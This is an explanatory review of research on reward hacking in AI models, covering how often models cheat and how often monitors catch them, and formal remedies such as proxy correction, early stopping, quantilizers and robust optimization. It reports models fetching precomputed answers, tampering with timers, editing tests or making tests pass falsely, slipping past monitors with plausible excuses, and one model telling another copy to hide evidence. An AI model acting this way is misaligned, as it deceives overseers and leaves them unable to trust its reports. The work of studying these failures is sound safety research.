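METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program. Instead, o3 found the answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timer. When METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

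Telling the model not to cheat made little difference in another of METR's tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) gives cheating rates of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the three-run difference may well be chance. The prompts that worked well on GPT-5 in *ImpossibleBench* told it what to do if the tests were wrong, which may be more useful than a general request to be honest.

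How often o3 hacked depended heavily on the test. It hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's sets of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, or because those tasks were harder.

In the 2025 report, METR wrote that o3 seemed to hack substantially more often than earlier models. The report is sometimes cited as evidence that newer models cheat more, but METR called this an impression and had not measured the overall frequency across models.

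### Newer models differ in more than capability

Companies have good reason to reduce cheating, because customers dislike software that only appears to work. A newer model has usually had more training in honest behaviour as well as more training in everything else. Claude Opus 4.1 cheats less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, but we can't tell from the two rates alone whether the extra capability helped or the alignment training outweighed a harmful effect of capability.

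Graders improve too. If a developer repairs the tests used in training, the next model has fewer chances to learn that cheating works, and it may then cheat less on every other test. But if a developer extends reinforcement learning to tasks that are hard to grade, the next model may have more chances to learn that cheating works.

Models also get harder tasks as they improve, and the evidence on how difficulty affects cheating is mixed. The small models in the experiments on scarce reward cheated more when honest success was difficult. In *ImpossibleBench*, however, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a project before it can find a shortcut, and a complicated project takes longer to understand.

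Finally, researchers can count only the cheating they detect, so the measured rate can fall even as models cheat more. If a model cheats on 20% of tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the cheats, the measured rate is 18%. If a later model cheats on 30% of tasks but hides it well enough that the monitor catches only half, the measured rate is 15%.

Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models as monitors. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on self-contained problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. Some of the cheats they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as a claim that older software needed the wrong behaviour to keep working.

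Some models also used a wider range of cheating methods than others. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which is easy to spot by comparing the files. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognized particular tests, kept count of earlier calls, or made unequal values appear equal. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 cheated at similar rates on the projects with contradictory tests, so two models can cheat about equally often but differ in the range of methods they use.

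METR finds the visible cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less visible cheating, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

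### How much harm does one exploit do?

None of these studies measures how the harm from a single exploit changes with capability. Passing a faulty test on a benchmark hurts nobody, and in 2025 METR described the cheating it had seen as relatively benign, if annoying. The programs usually failed in obvious ways, and the models often explained what they had done. METR was more concerned that cheating could hold back research on AI safety more than research on making models more capable, because success is harder to measure in safety research.

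Wang and colleagues predict in their survey that exploits will become more serious as models improve. The mildest is padding answers because the reward favours length. A more serious one is learning to manipulate the judge that scores the model, and the most serious is tampering with the tests, logs or tools people use to oversee it. This order is plausible, but Wang and colleagues offer their theory to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter", so they assume the trend that the other studies dispute.

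The harm also depends on what a model has access to. A chatbot that games its score can produce only a bad answer, while an agent with tools and a way out of its test environment could break into another company's systems. As models become more capable, developers give them more tools and longer assignments, so the harm from each exploit could grow even while exploits become rarer.

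## What keeps the damage from growing with capability?

Damage grows only when the objective misses something people value, the optimizer can change that thing and is under enough pressure to do so, and nobody corrects the objective in time. Limiting the optimizer's capability helps, but it gives up much of what people wanted from the system. Other remedies try to keep the capability and remove one of the other conditions.

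### Protecting what the objective omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level. The proxy scores the remaining attributes by their utility to people, given those levels. According to their Proposition 2, the proxy score then equals true utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy score also raises true utility.

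In the recommender example, utility is the sum of four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. Starting from $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, a robot that has to keep diversity and well-being at 1 can raise revenue and engagement quality to 7 each. Utility ends at 16, compared with 14.1 for a robot without this restriction. Starting from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, a robot that has to keep diversity and well-being at 7 can't raise the other two, because the squares already add up to 100. Utility stays at 16, although trading some diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement quality could have raised it to 20.

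This protection still works when the optimizer is more capable. If a better recommender can make the squares add up to 400, the protected version raises utility from 16 to 38.6, while the unprotected one ends at 28.3. Such a system is hard to build because it must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalizing changes to the overall state of the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do robustly. A broad penalty also discourages useful changes.

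### Correcting the objective in time

People can also revise the proxy as they see its effects. In the interactive version of the model, a human looks at the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Proposition 3 concerns the worst case, in which there is no limit on how much the robot may waste. It could destroy 1,000 units of diversity for every thousandth of a unit of extra revenue, and its proxy score would still rise. A sufficiently wasteful robot does harm before the next review, however soon that review comes. Switching the robot off immediately therefore gives the best guaranteed outcome, even though it gains nothing.

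Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume that utility is concave, that the constraint is convex, and that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes attributes more than its proxy gain requires. An attribute's sensitivity is the value people get from the next bit of the shared resource spent on it. They prove (Theorem 3) that if the proxy contains the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities, all strictly higher than the rest, then any small enough efficient step that raises the proxy also raises utility, because the robot is moving resources to where they do people more good.

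At $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivities, so the designers' original proxy was good. It became harmful only because they kept using it after all four attributes had reached 5.

Proposition 4 applies Theorem 3 over many small steps. At each review, the human gives the robot a new proxy made from the attributes that are currently most sensitive. If the robot moves at a speed of at most $v$ and the reviews are $\delta$ apart, it travels at most $v\delta$ between them. Improvement is guaranteed as long as that distance is small enough to keep the robot within the region where Theorem 3 holds.

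Suppose the designers review the recommender once a week. Starting from $(1, 1, 7, 7)$, it has to travel 6.4 units to reach the best state and 14.3 to reach the end of its path, where diversity and well-being are zero.

| Distance travelled in a week | Utility at the first review |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 6.4 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 18.7 |
| 15 | 14.1 |

The fastest recommender does all its damage before anyone reviews it. To limit it to half a unit between reviews, the same as the slowest recommender, the designers would have to review it every 5.6 hours or make it 30 times slower.

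The speed limit in Proposition 4 therefore limits capability. If a more capable robot can change the world faster, the guarantee covers it only if the robot doesn't use that ability or people also react faster. Designers could have another AI do the reviews, but that AI's mistakes would be a new source of error in the objective.

The limit also tightens as the state of the world improves. In the proof of Theorem 3, the guaranteed gain grows with the distance travelled times the gap between the sensitivities, while the possible loss grows with the square of the distance. The safe distance is therefore proportional to the gap, which shrinks to zero as the recommender approaches its best state, so a weekly review that is enough at first might later be too infrequent.

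The human must also know how sensitive every attribute is, including any that are hard to measure. In the model, the proxy can contain only a limited number of attributes, but any of them can be chosen. If designers can never put well-being into the proxy, they have to stop once well-being becomes one of the most sensitive attributes. They also need to be able to replace the proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the robot must not hinder this.

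Even with timely updates, progress can stall. At $(4, 4, 4, 7.2)$, utility is 19.2 and three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no proxy with two attributes meets the conditions of Theorem 3. The two remedies can be combined to avoid this (Proposition 5). The proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. In this example, the robot would trade some of the fourth attribute for one of the first three, and after enough rounds all four would approach 5 and utility would approach 20. In general, this procedure converges to the best possible state, but it requires a robot that is efficient, slow enough and able to hold constant the attributes its objective omits.

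### Stopping before true value falls

Karwowski and colleagues leave the proxy alone and limit the pressure. They measure how much a proxy differs from the true reward by the angle between their directions in the space of policies. If the designer knows that this angle is at most $\theta$, training should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|,$$

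where $\|R\|$ is the proxy's gain per unit of distance in its steepest direction. Beyond that point, some true reward consistent with the designer's bound would start to fall.

In the earlier example, a recommender could raise relevance $x$ to 1 and alarm $y$ to 3. The proxy was $x + y$ and the true value was $2x - y$. The angle between them is about 72°, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 1 on the second. The rule therefore stops training at the turn, where true value peaks at 1.

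A cautious rule also stops when continuing would have helped. If the true value were $x + y/2$, a designer with the same 72° bound would stop at a value of 1.5, although the end of the path is worth 2.5. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the random environments they used to measure how often true reward declines. It prevented a decline in every test but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. They recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

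The guarantee depends on having a correct upper bound on the angle. In the first example, a designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 40° would let training run to the end, where true value is −1. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of true reward where available.

The designer may need to re-estimate the angle for a more capable agent, because the angle depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a stronger recommender can also tamper with the counter that records watch-time, and each unit of tampering adds 1 to the proxy but subtracts 10 from true value. The angle then grows from 72° to about 120°. With the old bound, the rule would still permit the first stretch of training, even though that stretch now lowers true value. The designer would have to anticipate the tampering to set the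 right bound.

### Choosing less than the maximum

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top share $q$. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is probably safe, but a search for the highest score might pick the rotten one.

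A quantilizer takes any action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base distribution's. MIRI's example of a misspecified objective is an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Suppose an ordinary trader's actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash that costs a billion dollars, and that expected profits follow a normal distribution.

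| Actions it picks from | Average expected profit (standard deviations above the base) | Highest possible expected cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | $1,000 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | $10,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | $100,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | $1 million |

If crashing the market is the most profitable action, a maximizer will do it and cost people the full billion. Each tenfold cut in $q$ multiplies the possible cost by ten but adds less profit than the previous cut.

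*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If the harm that the proxy overlooks is at most $k$ on average under the base distribution, it is at most $k/q$ on average under the quantilizer. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this the important part of her work, because it applies when designers know a safe policy but know nothing about the hidden harm except that it is never negative.

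The guarantee fails if the proxy can also underrate actions by any amount. Suppose half of the base actions have a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 1,000. These effects average zero, yet the top 10% of actions by proxy score might all come from the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

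Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using demonstrations by people:

- In Mountain Car, the car should reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards being further to the right.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward.
- In Video Pinball, the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the proxy counts only the points.

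Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and in Hopper only the strictest one, which learned from the top 1% of demonstrations, did much better than imitation. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. A trained network only approximates the distribution in the theorem, which may be why the guarantee predicted the results poorly.

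The cost bound doesn't depend on how well the agent ranks actions, so better search cannot break it if the base distribution stays the same. But the bound also limits usefulness. If one researcher in a billion would come up with a particular cancer treatment, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will propose it, on average, at most once in ten million attempts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says limits on the amount of optimization are unlikely to be worthwhile, because they restrict all planning and execution. It also discusses limiting how far ahead an agent plans, as *MONA* does, which leaves short-term performance intact.

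Repeated choices weaken the protection too. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions six times in a row can make some sequences a million times more likely, which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a certainty. Ranking whole policies instead of single actions avoids this. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for a related approach, and the algorithm runs in reasonable time in small, fully described environments. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem for large models.

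The base distribution may also become less safe over time. A system that only has to reach a good enough score might do so by building a maximizer. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unusual under the base distribution. That argument weakens as handing work to powerful AI agents becomes an ordinary human action.

### Preparing for the worst plausible objective

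A designer who doesn't know the true reward can instead train an agent to do well under the worst reward that is still plausible. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* does this with the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires the proxy and true reward to have a correlation of $r$ on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. The method in *Correlated Proxies* penalizes an agent for departing from the reference policy. The newer method looks for the policy that scores highest when each policy is judged by whichever reward with the required correlation is worst for it.

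Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let $\chi^2$ be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the frequencies of states and actions have changed and weights large relative increases heavily. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

The second square root measures how much of the change in behaviour was unnecessary for the proxy gain. With $r = 0.5$ and $G = 1$, a policy with $\chi^2 = 1.2$ is certain to improve true reward by at least 0.11, but with $\chi^2 = 2$, true reward might fall by as much as 0.37. With a better proxy, $r = 0.9$, the policy with $\chi^2 = 2$ is certain to improve true reward by at least 0.46.

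Karwowski and colleagues derived an objective of the same form, which rewards movement in the proxy's direction and penalizes sideways movement by a factor of $\tan\theta$. The two penalties match if $r = \cos\theta$, although the two papers measure distance differently. The formula also prevents a failure of KL penalties, under which heavy-tailed errors can let a policy gain a lot of proxy reward with little KL divergence. Because $\chi^2$ is always at least $G^2$, a policy whose proxy reward rises by 10 standard deviations must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 100.

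The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato simulations, and on a language model with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. It had better worst-case results than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case results are weaker evidence, because the new method trains directly for the worst case. The traffic and pandemic tasks provide stronger evidence. There, the researchers drew 1,000 plausible rewards at each of several correlations, and the new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

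A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known attributes with unknown weights. It did best when that assumption was right and worse when the true reward included attributes missing from the proxy. Designing for uncertain weights therefore protects less against missing attributes than against wrong weights.

Two gaps matter as agents become more capable. First, the researchers know of no principled way to choose $r$, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. Second, the correlation gives no information about states the reference policy never visits, which a stronger agent is more likely to discover. The penalty for entering these states is infinite in theory, but a neural network estimates it, and agents sometimes entered them anyway. Training the network more thoroughly reduced these visits, but a stronger agent may be better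 at finding places where the estimate is still too low. The reported worst-case results leave out runs that entered unfamiliar states, so they don't measure the damage there.

### Can better objectives keep up?

Progress in AI also produces better reward models and graders. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the argument that better optimization amplifies harm when the ability to avoid or correct errors in the objective doesn't improve with it. If both improve, the outcome depends on how fast each improves relative to the other.

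On the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with the invented values used earlier, a better reward model raised the peak in true reward and moved it from 7.4 to 20 nats. Suppose the old system stopped at its peak. A new system trained against the better reward model overoptimizes beyond 20 nats, but it leaves people worse off than the old system did only beyond about 63 nats. An improved objective can therefore leave people better off even when the optimizer goes past the peak.

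How much a better grader helps depends on the kind of error. A stronger grader may notice that a proof is false when a weaker one would accept it. But if people rate videos without knowing how the videos affect viewers' sleep, a larger reward model can match their ratings perfectly and still leave sleep out. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't fix this, so someone would have to collect information about sleep.

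For errors that a stronger grader can catch, the damage depends partly on whether checking remains easier than deceiving. A more capable model can write a more convincing false proof, and a grader from the same model family may share its blind spots. If checking a proof takes much less skill than making a false one convincing, graders can keep catching false proofs even when they are weaker than the models they judge.

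Most existing experiments change the size of either the policy or the grader, while those using direct preference optimization change both at once. A more informative experiment would enlarge the policy and the grader at different rates, use tasks hard enough that the weaker graders misjudge some answers, and have people with plenty of time judge the results.
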